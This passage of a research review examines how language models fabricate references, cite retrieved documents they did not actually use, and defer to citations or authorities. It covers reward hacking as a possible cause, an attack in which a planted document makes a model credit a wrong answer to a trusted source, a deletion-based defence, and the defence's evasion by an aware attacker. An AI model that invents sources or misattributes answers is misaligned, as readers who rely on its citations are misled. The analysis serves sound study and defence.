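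### Testing the causal claim

A proper test of the effect of required citations involves asking the same models the same questions with and without the requirement. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, did this with 900 questions on US federal case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had a well-known work as the correct reference, a third had a real but rarely cited one, and a third had no correct reference. The twelve open-weight models tested were three base models and nine versions of them from later stages of training.

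Each model received every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, and another added a demand for at least two references. A third said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing at a source. The last didn't mention references but asked for at least three detailed paragraphs, to check whether longer answers alone would lead to more invented ones.

When models with further training were given the question alone, 34% of their answers contained a fabricated reference. When the prompt also demanded references, 74% did. Asking for a longer answer raised the share only to 45%, so length alone does not explain the increase.

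The base models' rate fell instead, from 9% to 1%, but they seldom cited anything, so the drop probably reflects a failure to follow the instruction. A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, followed the instruction more readily, and its rate rose from 48% to 72%.

Some of the increase arises because an answer counts as fabricated if any of its references is, so more references mean more chances to fail. If each reference has a 34% chance of being false, at least one of two independent references will be false 56% of the time. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of references, the difference in how base and further-trained models responded to the demand shrank considerably but did not disappear. Whether the increase comes from the number of references hardly matters to a reader, because the demand produced the extra references.

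Permitting uncertainty had the opposite effect. The share of answers with any reference fell from 67.7% to 31.9%, and for all three kinds of question, fabrication was lower than when the prompt contained only the question. Requiring references therefore increased fabrication, and permitting uncertainty reduced it. But the prompt that permitted uncertainty did not also require references, so the experiment does not show which effect would be stronger if a prompt did both.

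*Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared a strict demand for citations with a lenient one on GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model. The strict prompt required exactly three DOIs and forbade hedging. The lenient prompt allowed up to three DOIs, or none with a statement of uncertainty. Under the lenient prompt, about 75% of answers gave no DOI and stated uncertainty. Under the strict prompt, only 25% to 35% gave exactly three DOIs, and many of the rest hedged or gave none. Each condition had only 20 questions. The researchers checked the form of the DOIs but did not look them up, so the test shows a change in the model's willingness to cite but can't show whether the DOIs were real.

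Naboulsi also considered why further training makes models more prone to invention. One possibility is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to capture. A simple evaluator that used only surface features of the references scored the final trained version's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because it cited more. A developer who rewarded citations without checking them could therefore be rewarding invented ones. But Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, and models that had simply learned to follow instructions would behave in much the same way.

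The models' activations carry some information about which references are false. In one eight-billion-parameter model, a linear classifier separated fabricated references from real ones with an AUROC of 0.886 on new questions. Chen, Quan and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 for individual fields in Qwen2.5-32B. As with harmful answers, this signal does not by itself stop the model from continuing, and it does not show that the model could identify doubtful references if asked.

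### Commercial models and research agents

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten commercially available models without search and collected 69,557 references. The share that failed verification ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Newer models were not always better. The failure rate for OpenAI's small model had fallen from 45.3% a generation earlier, while the rate for Anthropic's had risen from 48.8%.

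These rates depend heavily on how closely a reference has to match a database record. With a looser threshold, Haiku 4.5's rate fell to 22.8%, and the highest rate in the study was 23.8%. The looser threshold is probably more accurate, because 71 of 75 sampled references that passed only the looser test were real.

Requests for "recent and influential" works led to more failures than requests for "seminal and foundational" ones in all ten models. Naser gives failure rates of 74.1% and 55.0%. Both are above the study's overall rate of 42%, so they can't cover all the references, and the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. When prompts did not ask for references, the models gave none in 3,030 answers. The models Naboulsi tested often cited works without being instructed to, presumably because the questions were about finding works.

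Other recent tests without search found high rates of invented references. *GhostCite* (2026) covered 13 models and 375,440 references in 40 fields, and found rates from 14% to 95%. It also found that invalid references were becoming more common in published papers. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), most responses contained at least one reference to a paper that no index listed. Even references to real papers could contain errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave as many verifiable references as Claude Opus 4.6 but named the right authors less than half as often.

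Search helps a lot, especially when the user already knows which work to cite. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for each reference in BibTeX, a standard format. With search on, the models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of references were correct in every field. Accuracy was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026.

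The models invented only 1.8% of the fields, while 10.1% were missing, including 16% of DOIs. BibTeX allows entries without a DOI, and the models seem to have used that option. This fits the case for making fields optional, but search and the named papers may explain much of the difference from earlier results.

When models have to find sources themselves, they may also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined links from eight models with search and two deep research agents, which carry out many searches and write a long report. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question, compared with 41 for OpenAI's agent. But it also had the highest rate of invented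 links, at 13.3%, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's.

### Checking that a cited work exists

Most automatic checks look up a reference in databases and measure how well it matches the closest record. Zhao and colleagues used the score

$$s = 0.60\,t + 0.20\,a + 0.15\,y + 0.05\,v,$$

where $t$, $a$, $y$ and $v$ measure agreement on title, authors, year and venue, each from 0 to 1. A reference counted as existing at 0.85 or above, as fabricated below 0.60 and as unresolved in between.

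The middle category is unavoidable with such a score, because a real article with entirely wrong authors scores 0.80, while an invented title that is 70% similar to a real one scores 0.82 if it has that article's authors, year and venue. Between 36% and 61% of references in the study were unresolved. A manual check of 35 of them found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real. When the researchers reassigned the unresolved references in these proportions, the highest rate of existing references rose from 47.5% to 52%, and fabrication rates ranged from 33% to 75%.

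The next table shows how the methods performed when researchers compared them with a second check.

| Study | Method | Second check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two databases | 100 references, by hand | 31 of 32 "existing" and 29 of 33 "fabricated" labels correct |
| Naser | Three databases | 225 references, by an AI model with search | 8 of 75 "hallucinated" references were real |
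| Chen, Quan and colleagues | One database, then an AI model with search | 200 labels, by two experts | 93% agreement |
| Naboulsi | Several databases | 50 references, by hand | 46% agreement |
| Naboulsi | Databases, then an AI model with search | 150 references, by hand | 72% accuracy |

Naboulsi's combined method had earlier scored 96% on the sample of 50, but 88% of those references were real, so a checker that approved everything would have scored 88%. The larger sample was a harder test because it contained more fabrications. Database checks can also mislabel references as real, as they did with 8 of 20 references in the larger sample. Naboulsi corrected for this by rechecking references labelled real, and the measured effect of demanding citations grew.

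Agreement between models is a rough way to check whether a reference is real without using a database. In Naser's data, 16.5% of titles cited by only one model matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those cited by three or more. Keeping only the second group would exclude many real but obscure works.

Rao and colleagues' tool, urlhealth, tests whether a web link loads and then searches for a copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A dead link with an archived copy was once real, and one without a copy is probably an invention. The archive is incomplete, so the tool can mistake a real page that has disappeared for an invented one. Some sites also block automated visits, and the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A live link shows only that the page exists,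 not that it supports the claim.

Models can use such tools to correct their own citations. Rao and Callison-Burch had models revise their BibTeX against database records, which raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3%. With urlhealth, GPT-5.1 cut its share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also ended below 1%. The much smaller GPT-5-nano still had 7.5% after up to 14 rounds of correction, because it kept proposing links the tool had already rejected.

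## Whether the source a retrieval system cites is the source it used

A system that answers from retrieved documents should invent fewer references, because each citation only has to point to a document already in the prompt. Rao and colleagues found that models that write out web addresses still invent some of them. A citation to a real document can also mislead if the answer came from somewhere else.

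Suppose the history society loads three documents about its lighthouse into such a system: a visitor leaflet, the harbour register and a newspaper article. A visitor asks when the lamp was first lit, and the system answers "1871" and cites the register. The visitor will probably assume the model found the date there. But the model may have taken the date from the leaflet, or reproduced it from its training data, and cited the register because that document is about the same lighthouse.

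### How a citation marker gets into an answer

Citation markers are usually document numbers that the model writes as ordinary tokens and that software then turns into links. The model usually writes the claim before the marker, so it can pick the number of a document that fits the claim even if the claim came from somewhere else. No part of the process records which passage influenced what the model wrote.

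Some systems that add citations in a second pass over the finished draft have the same gap. Command R+, which Cohere trained for this kind of work, first predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, then writes the answer without citations, then rewrites it with them. Guo points out in *CiteShade* (2026) that the usual designs do not require a citation marker to name the source that caused the answer.

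Citation markers also depend on features that have little to do with evidence. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), researchers turned prose passages into bulleted lists without changing a word, and estimated that this raised the citation rate by 6.7 percentage points. Some of the rise could reflect real influence on the answer, since a list may be easier to use. When Guo gave a small model three ordinary documents, the model cited the second in 25% of its answers and the first in 6%. *OmniTrace* (2026) asked models to cite parts of documents, audio and video. Of 120 audio answers that gave a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions.

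### Existence, support and influence

A reader can ask three separate things about a citation, and each needs a different check.

| Question | Check | Result if the citation is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up | The register is in the archive |
| Does it support the claim? | Compare the claim with its text | The register gives 1871 |
| Did it influence the answer? | Change or remove it and run the model again | The answer changes |

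*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful only if the source also helped cause the statement.

Whether a source influenced the answer may not matter when the source supports the claim. A visitor who opens the register and finds 1871 has good evidence for the date, however the model arrived at it. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) calls a passage that agrees with a claim it did not produce "evidence lacking confirmatory power", which seems too strong. Influence matters more to people who trust a citation without opening it, and to anyone who has to trace an error back to its source document.

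### The 57% figure

Wallat and colleagues also found that up to 57% of citations may result from what they call post-rationalisation, in which the model answers from memory and then looks for a document that supports the answer.

The researchers had Command R+ answer real users' questions using five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each. They took short cited statements from the answers, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They then added each statement to the end of a different document, where it had no factual context, and ran the question again to see whether the model would now cite that document.

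The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when that document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. A bare phrase was therefore often enough to get a document cited, which suggests that the model was partly matching words.

The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited in the worst of three conditions, so it doesn't mean that 57% of citations in ordinary answers are false. The test also doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the document that originally supported the statement was probably still in the prompt. The model may have used that document and then added an unnecessary citation. Wallat and colleagues tested one model on one set of questions, and the model repeated the original statement in only 63% to 70% of the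 new answers. They acknowledge that the test assumes the added text did not change how the model reached its answer.

### Changing a fact in the documents

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether answers came from memory. They looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false number has relied on the passages, and one that repeats the original has relied on memory.

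For example, when the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. But when they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages, which no longer gave that date. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Claims from memory | Of these, with a citation | Claims from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
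| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

Claims from memory were much rarer than one might infer from the 57% figure. In the four larger models, however, nearly all of them carried a citation, so a reader could not have identified them by looking for missing citations.

The rates depend heavily on how the researchers altered the passages. When they at first left the original numbers in the passages' titles, where a model could still read them, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.7% instead of 8.2%. Moving the dates by only two to five years, instead of the usual 18 to 40, lowered it to 4.6%, presumably because a slightly wrong date is easier to accept. The test therefore partly measures resistance to implausible evidence. It also reveals little about the usual case, in which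 memory and passage agree and either could have produced the answer.

Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect claims the model had made from memory, using classifiers that judge whether a passage supports a sentence. The main classifier did no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory cites a source that agrees with its answer, so the support check passes. This explains ordinary use well but doesn't fit their own test, where the altered passages contradicted the claims from memory. A reliable classifier should have flagged the contradiction, so the failure seems partly due to the classifiers.

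### The origin of a marker inside the model

If a model cites a document because it used that document to answer, the parts of the model that produce the answer should also produce the citation. To test this, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple factual questions twice, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated one. They copied activations from one run into the other, one part of the model at a time. After each change, they measured how likely the model was to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, rather than a full stop.

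Many parts of the model contributed. Early layers linked a name in the document, such as "Uganda" in a sentence about its capital, to the same name in the question. Swapping the activations at the name in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. Disrupting one attention head in the middle layers removed over 60% of the tendency to cite, but no single head could restore most of it. The activations at the answer were not among the strongest influences.

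The researchers also made the components they had identified 20% stronger. This restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. They conclude that the model may use shallow cues to decide whether to cite, in a process that runs alongside answering.

The documents Van Dort and Heuss used make this conclusion less certain. The unrelated documents were about other subjects, so the model could tell them from the relevant ones just by matching names. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. They also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than it appears. They studied only one model, mostly with one document at a time.

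### Citation manipulation in MITRE ATLAS

Attackers can exploit readers' trust in citations. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists "Citations" under a broader technique, the manipulation of "trusted output components", which also covers links, suggested follow-up actions and details about retrieved documents. The stated purpose is to make a response appear trustworthy.

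The entry names three variants: giving the wrong citation, making up a new one, and giving "the right citation but for adversary-provided data". MITRE rates the technique's maturity as "Demonstrated", whereas it rates jailbreaks as "Realized". (Guo credits the entry with four variants, including bias towards authoritative sources, but the July 2026 version lists only these three.)

Looking up the source catches a made-up citation, and checking whether the source supports or influenced the answer can catch a wrong one. None of these checks detects the third variant. If somebody plants a false leaflet in the society's archive and the system correctly cites it, the leaflet exists, supports the answer and caused it, so the society would have to judge whether the leaflet itself is reliable.

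### Measuring influence by deletion

In September 2026, Guo showed that one hostile document among those retrieved could lead a model to give a wrong answer and credit it to a trusted source. To find out which document was responsible, Guo removed each one in turn and measured how much the answer changed.

The method compares the model's probabilities for the tokens of the answer with all the documents present and with one removed. For document $i$, the effect is

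$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid Q, S) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\})\big)$$

added up over the positions in the answer, leaving out the citation markers. $Q$ is the question, $S$ the set of documents, and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence that Qi and colleagues used to compare models before and after safety training. It is zero if removing the document changes nothing. If the answer cites document $b$, the causal citation gap is

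$$\text{gap} = \max_i \Delta_i - \Delta_b.$$

The gap is zero when the cited document had the largest effect. Suppose that deleting the society's documents one at a time gives these results:

| Document removed | Effect on the answer | Gap if the answer cites it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Visitor leaflet | 1.9 | 0 |
| 2. Harbour register | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 3. Newspaper article | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The answer cites the register, so the gap is 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. Most of the effect on the answer came from the leaflet, and hardly any came from the register.

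A support check can't reveal this. If the register gives 1868, the check will usefully report that the register doesn't support "1871". But it compares the claim only with the register, not with the leaflet. Even a search of all three documents would show only that the leaflet contains the date, not that the model took it from there.

Guo also tried a support check that used a language model as the judge. In the two main tests, it rejected all but one or two of the 13 wrong answers credited to the trusted source. However, it raised too many false alarms to be usable. It rejected 29 of 49 citations in answers produced without any attack, and many of its mistakes involved sentences such as "this information is from document 2", which make no factual claim to check.

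The documents a model cites can also differ from those that influence its answer when nobody is attacking. In *OmniTrace*, hiding the parts of a document chosen by an attribution method affected one model's answer 1.7 times as much as hiding the same number of parts the model had cited. For audio the ratio was 3.1, and for video there was no difference. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) describe a model that was asked whether two film directors had the same nationality. It answered correctly and its citations passed an audit, yet removing one cited document had little effect, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. This is a single example, and the measure was crude because it counted changes of wording and used a threshold set so that about half of all documents would count as influential.

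### Deletion as a defence

Guo turned the measurement into a defence. The software calculates the gap for each answer with a citation and flags the answer if the gap exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that 95% of answers produced without an attack are not flagged. When the software flags an answer, it removes the document with the largest effect and has the model answer again.

With $k$ documents, the full check takes $k+1$ runs of the model, so three documents need four runs. Faizan and Alharthi switched off a similar measurement for their full set of 7,405 questions because of the computation it required. Guo's faster version sometimes saves one of the four runs by testing only the most likely documents, but it catches fewer bad citations.

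The next table shows how the full defence performed on Guo's main test model with two kinds of hostile document. The figures are percentages.

| Measure | Document with open instructions | Document resembling reference text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers credited to the trusted source | 13 | 13 |
| Share of these that the defence caught | 77 | 46 |
| Other answers with citations flagged by mistake | 6 | 15 |
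| Wrong answers still credited after the defence | 3 | 7 |

The model recovered the correct answer in about 40% of flagged cases, and its accuracy without an attack stayed at 46%. Each test had only 100 questions, and the defence caught ten of 13 bad answers in one and six of 13 in the other.

Attacks are presumably much rarer in ordinary use. If one answer in 1,000 resulted from an attack, a threshold that clears 95% of normal answers could flag up to 50 sound answers and would catch the attack perhaps half the time. For each false alarm, the software would also remove the document that had helped the model most.

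The defence worked less well on models that cite more. Even without an attack, the 95th percentile of the gap was 14.7 for Phi-4-mini and 101.8 for Qwen3-4B. At thresholds that high, the defence caught nothing, and at a threshold of zero it wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of answers. Guo concludes that these models' citations were poorly grounded to begin with.

Some of the gaps may occur even though the model used the document it cited. The test questions required information from several documents, and an answer can rely on two but cite only one. If the two documents' effects are 1.9 and 1.5 and the answer cites the second, the gap is 0.4. Longer answers can also have larger gaps, because the effects add up over more tokens.

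Deletion can also miss influence. If the leaflet and the newspaper both give 1871, removing either leaves the other, so neither seems to matter. When Abbas and colleagues used deletion to tell whether claims came from memory or from passages, its AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.67. *Jevidence* (2026) found that when removing a single passage changed the model's prediction, deletion could locate the evidence that human annotators had marked. It failed when other passages repeated the evidence or the model could answer without the document.

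A citation with a zero gap can also be unsound. When the hostile document resembled reference text, the trusted document had the largest effect in seven of the 13 wrong answers. Guo classes those seven citations as honest and reports that the hostile document was the main cause in only five cases, which lowers the attack's success rate from 13% to 5%. But the trusted document contained no evidence for the wrong answers, so the citations would still mislead a reader. A document can influence an answer's wording without supplying its facts, so citations need to be checked for both influence and support.

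When an attacker knew about the defence and tried to increase the cited document's influence, the share of wrong answers credited to the trusted source rose from 13% to 21%, and 12% remained after the defence had run.

### Which models were most exposed

Guo tested six open-weight models and found that models more inclined to cite were generally more vulnerable to the attack, regardless of size. The table shows percentages for one of the two question sets. The last column shows the highest rate across seven versions of the attack.

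| Model | Cited the trusted source without an attack | Wrong answers credited to it under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25 | 13 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36 | 84 |
| Phi-4-mini | 41 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65 | 40 |

The relationship is looser than Guo's summary implies. A model that almost never cites will rarely attribute a wrong answer to a source, which explains the first row. Among the others, Gemma was by far the most exposed even though it cited only moderately often, and Guo attributes its highest rate to its readiness to follow instructions. All six models are small and were given only three documents per question, so these rates may not apply to large commercial systems.

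Stricter demands for citations may add to the problem. When Guo used a prompt with a firmer requirement to cite every claim, the rate for one version of the attack rose from 13% to 29%. That prompt also included an instruction to cite both sides when sources conflicted, which could explain part of the rise. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, showing Qwen2.5-7B four examples of cited answers instead of none raised the share of claims from memory from 5.4% to 12.6%. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out, but it can do neither if it has to put a document number after every sentence.

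## How an attached citation changes what a model accepts

Models not only invent references and cite documents they did not use, but also read citations that others supply. A user may paste in a claim with its source, a retrieved document may contain footnotes, and a model that grades other models' answers may find references in them. Suppose a volunteer at the history society asks a model to check whether the lighthouse lamp first shone in 1871, and attributes the date to a 2014 article in a maritime history journal. If the article doesn't exist, the reference adds no evidence for the date.

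One hypothesis is that models treat the form of a reference as evidence, and so accept a claim more readily when it has one. A rival hypothesis is that a reference can prompt scrutiny and make a model more sceptical. To tell them apart, a test needs both true and false claims. If a model accepts a share $a_T$ of true claims and $a_F$ of false ones, then

$$\text{errors on true claims} = 1 - a_T, \qquad \text{errors on false claims} = a_F.$$

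If citations make the model more likely to accept both true and false claims, it will wrongly reject fewer true claims and wrongly accept more false ones. If they make it more sceptical, the opposite will happen.

### AuthorityBench

AuthorityBench, a test set from June 2026, pairs true and false claims with real and fabricated citations. It is described in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026). The researchers turned 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine from existing datasets into 220,564 prompts. Each citation gave an author, a venue such as a journal, and a year. The researchers also presented each claim without a citation for comparison.

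They tested seven models and used another model, Qwen3-8B, to check whether each response was wrong. The table shows error rates in per cent, and the last column gives the effect of adding a fabricated citation to a false claim.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | False claim, no citation | Errors on false claims after adding a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
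| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 39.9 | fell |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6 | 37.3 | 21.0 | fell |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1 | 47.1 | 17.0 | fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5 | 22.7 | 11.2 | rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9 | 40.6 | 21.5 | rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0 | 24.1 | 42.2 | rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0 | 16.3 | 19.4 | no clear change |

Fabricated citations raised errors on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points according to the paper, though its figures for the three smallest models differ from the table by up to a point. Real citations also raised errors in six of the models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the increase was 15.6 points with real citations and 19.6 with fabricated ones, so most of the effect on that model did not depend on whether the cited work existed, which it had no way to look up.

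Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims in some models, by amounts ranging from 6.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13.9 for Llama, but raised them by up to 4.6 points in the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini.

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning under "authority pressure". This is odd, because the citations supported those claims, and a model that deferred to them would have agreed. In Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, errors rose on true claims and fell on false ones, as the scrutiny hypothesis predicts. These models seem to have rejected more of both true and false claims. In the Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, errors rose on both, which neither hypothesis alone predicts. No model showed the pattern expected from simple deference.

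This interpretation assumes, as the researchers suggest, that a model denies a true claim when it makes an error on it. But the judge recorded only whether a response was wrong. A model might have accepted the claim and then invented details about the cited study, which could add errors on both true and false claims.

Some denials of true claims may also be reasonable. "According to Marsh, the lamp first shone in 1871" is false if Marsh never wrote about the lamp, even if the date is right. The same problem affects the real citations for general knowledge. That dataset had no citation details, so the researchers borrowed them from the other three fields, and a claim about a pop group might have come with a genuine medical paper. General knowledge was also the most vulnerable field, where the error rate for true claims with fabricated citations reached 78% in Llama and 77% in Claude Haiku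 4.5.

Mismatched citations caused more errors than matching ones in most comparisons. When DeepSeek assessed legal claims, it made errors on 7.0% of claims with a legal citation and 35.7% of claims with a citation from another field. This fits the idea that a mismatched citation makes models less likely to accept a claim.

The smaller effects are less certain. Two researchers who checked 1,500 responses agreed on 90.7% of them, so even people found some cases hard to judge. If the judge model made slightly different mistakes on responses to cited claims, that alone could account for a rise of three or four points. Four of the seven models answered only a balanced sample of 15,000 prompts, but for Llama and Gemma 3 4B, results on such a sample closely matched those on the full set.

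The paper reports that true claims with fabricated citations had the highest error rate in every model. Its figures contradict this for Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek, which made more errors on false claims without a citation.

### Journal prestige and citation layout

Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 venues into four tiers of prestige and found no consistent trend in error rates across the tiers in any model, which suggests that models don't weigh a citation by the quality of its source. Error rates differed by 0.5 to 3.7 points between tiers, and an invented citation to a low-ranked journal had about as much effect as one to *Nature*. The region suggested by the author's surname made no meaningful difference either.

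Layout mattered more, with differences of 4 to 17 points depending on the model. Opening with "According to" and the source was among the two riskiest layouts in five of the seven models. Giving only an author and year was the safest layout in six of them. Footnotes lowered errors slightly in Gemma 3 4B but raised them by 5.5 points in Phi-4 Mini.

Together, these results suggest that models respond more to the presence and position of a reference than to its prestige. However, the way a reference is laid out can change what a sentence claims. "According to Marsh" turns a statement about a lamp into a statement about what Marsh wrote, while a footnote leaves the sentence unchanged. Prestige is only a rough guide to whether a particular claim is true, so ignoring it is not necessarily a mistake.

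In other tasks, reputation does affect models. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), AI referees raised their scores by an average of 0.25 points when told that a paper came from a world-leading laboratory. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences among sources largely followed measures of standing, such as a journal's citation record, with some unexplained exceptions.

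*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) tested how models that read images judge the credibility of news articles. The name, logo or web address of a well-known outlet could outweigh the evidence in the article, but a named author or the page layout could not. Reputation may therefore matter most when the model recognises the source and has to judge sources or choose between them, and a journal title inside an invented reference may not be enough to sway it.

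### FalseCite

An earlier test set, FalseCite, contains 82,000 false claims and no true ones. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2026) tests three older models on these claims without a citation, with a random fabricated citation, and with a fabricated citation on a related topic. The table shows error rates in per cent.

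| Model | No citation | Random citation | Related citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5 | 77.9 | 70.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6 | 53.3 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 63.6 | 61.0 |

All three models made more errors with citations, as the evidence hypothesis predicts. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest error rate without a citation but the largest increase when one was added. In AuthorityBench, the newer GPT-5.4 mini made fewer errors on false claims with fabricated citations. Training may have made OpenAI's small models more likely to reject such claims, but the two tests used different prompts and judges, so the comparison is only suggestive.

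FalseCite's judge, GPT-4.1, was right only 75.2% of the time on a separate set of responses. It had no internet access and tended to accept plausible citations and reject implausible ones. This could explain why random citations appeared to do more harm than related ones, because the judge was more likely to label a response as an error when it merely repeated an absurd citation.

### Endorsements by sources and experts

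Deference is much clearer when the prompt supplies an answer and attributes it to a trustworthy source. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and added a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In seven of the models, the note overturned between 44.7% (GPT-5.4) and 87.5% (Grok-4.20) of the answers that had been correct without it. In the eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, it overturned only 0.6%.

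The note's effect depended on how it described the source as well as on the answer it suggested. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion had the least effect and a "verified" source the most. When the same wrong answer came from a user claiming to be an expert, it barely affected GPT-5.4 or Grok-4.20. Developers have trained models not to agree automatically with users, but that training evidently doesn't carry over fully to sources.

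These results are compatible with AuthorityBench. An invented reference contains details that may look unfamiliar or out of place, whereas a note that calls its source "verified" has no such details to question. The tasks also differed, since the models assessed a claim in one case and had to produce an answer in the other.

Models also respond to an endorser's rank. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, followed by a one-line hint naming the answer a certain person favoured. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.3% without a hint. A wrong hint from a first-year medical student lowered the score by 1.9 points, and the same hint from a board-certified physician lowered it by 35.6. The physician's wrong hints also made the model more confident in its answers.

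A correct hint from the physician raised the score by 38.1 points, but a correct hint from the first-year student lowered it by 12.7. Two Gemma models also lost 8 to 9 points after correct hints from the student. The same model can therefore defer to a high-ranking source and doubt a correct answer because it came from a low-ranking one.

Mammen and colleagues reduced the deference by changing the models' activations. They subtracted the average activations for answers in a novice's style from those for answers in an expert's style, then removed this difference as the models ran. When a physician's hint was wrong, accuracy moved back towards its level without a hint.

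Kumar and Chopra removed a direction computed from prompts with and without a source's endorsement. This cut Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2%. Three other model families improved by 16 to 30 points, while Gemma 4 barely changed. The researchers did not test whether the models could still learn from a correct source, which is the reason for giving them sources.

A follow-up study by some of the same researchers, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), casts some doubt on these remedies. They measured how a physician's wrong hint changed three models' activations on each question. Adding each question's own change to its activations without the hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the wrong answers, but adding the average change reproduced at most 7%. Their conclusion that simple corrections of this kind won't work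 goes too far, because they tested whether adding an average direction could cause deference but didn't test whether removing one could reduce it.

Asking a model to reason step by step did not reliably fix the problem either. In one case, Gemma-2-9B worked out a patient's test results correctly, then chose the physician's answer even though it contradicted that reasoning.

### Records and independent checks

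Information can also look authoritative because it arrives as a retrieved record. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of a made-up item and gave it a false code. The model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials when it came from a lookup tool, but in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. A repeat of the test gave 7 of 24 and none of 24.

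However, the model also accepted the record when it was not formatted as a tool result. When the prompt announced the record in advance, the model adopted the false code in all 60 trials that presented the record as ordinary text and in 57 of 60 that presented it as a tool result. The record was also the only evidence available, so using it was not unreasonable.

Labelling the record "unchecked" and adding other cautions did not help. The model still adopted the false code in 15 of 24 trials, and it accepted a correct code in only 3 of 12, down from 11 of 12. When Bronder instead gave the model a reliable tool for checking the code, it used the tool every time and adopted none of 96 false codes. Each test was small and covered a single artificial task.

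### Models that grade answers

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers, so a grader that favours references could reward invented ones. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and asked which was correct. The wrong answers contained fabricated citations and academic language. They then tried two remedies, warning the model about authority bias before it graded and asking it to criticise its own decision afterwards. The table shows the percentage of pairs each model judged correctly.

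| Grader | No remedy | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
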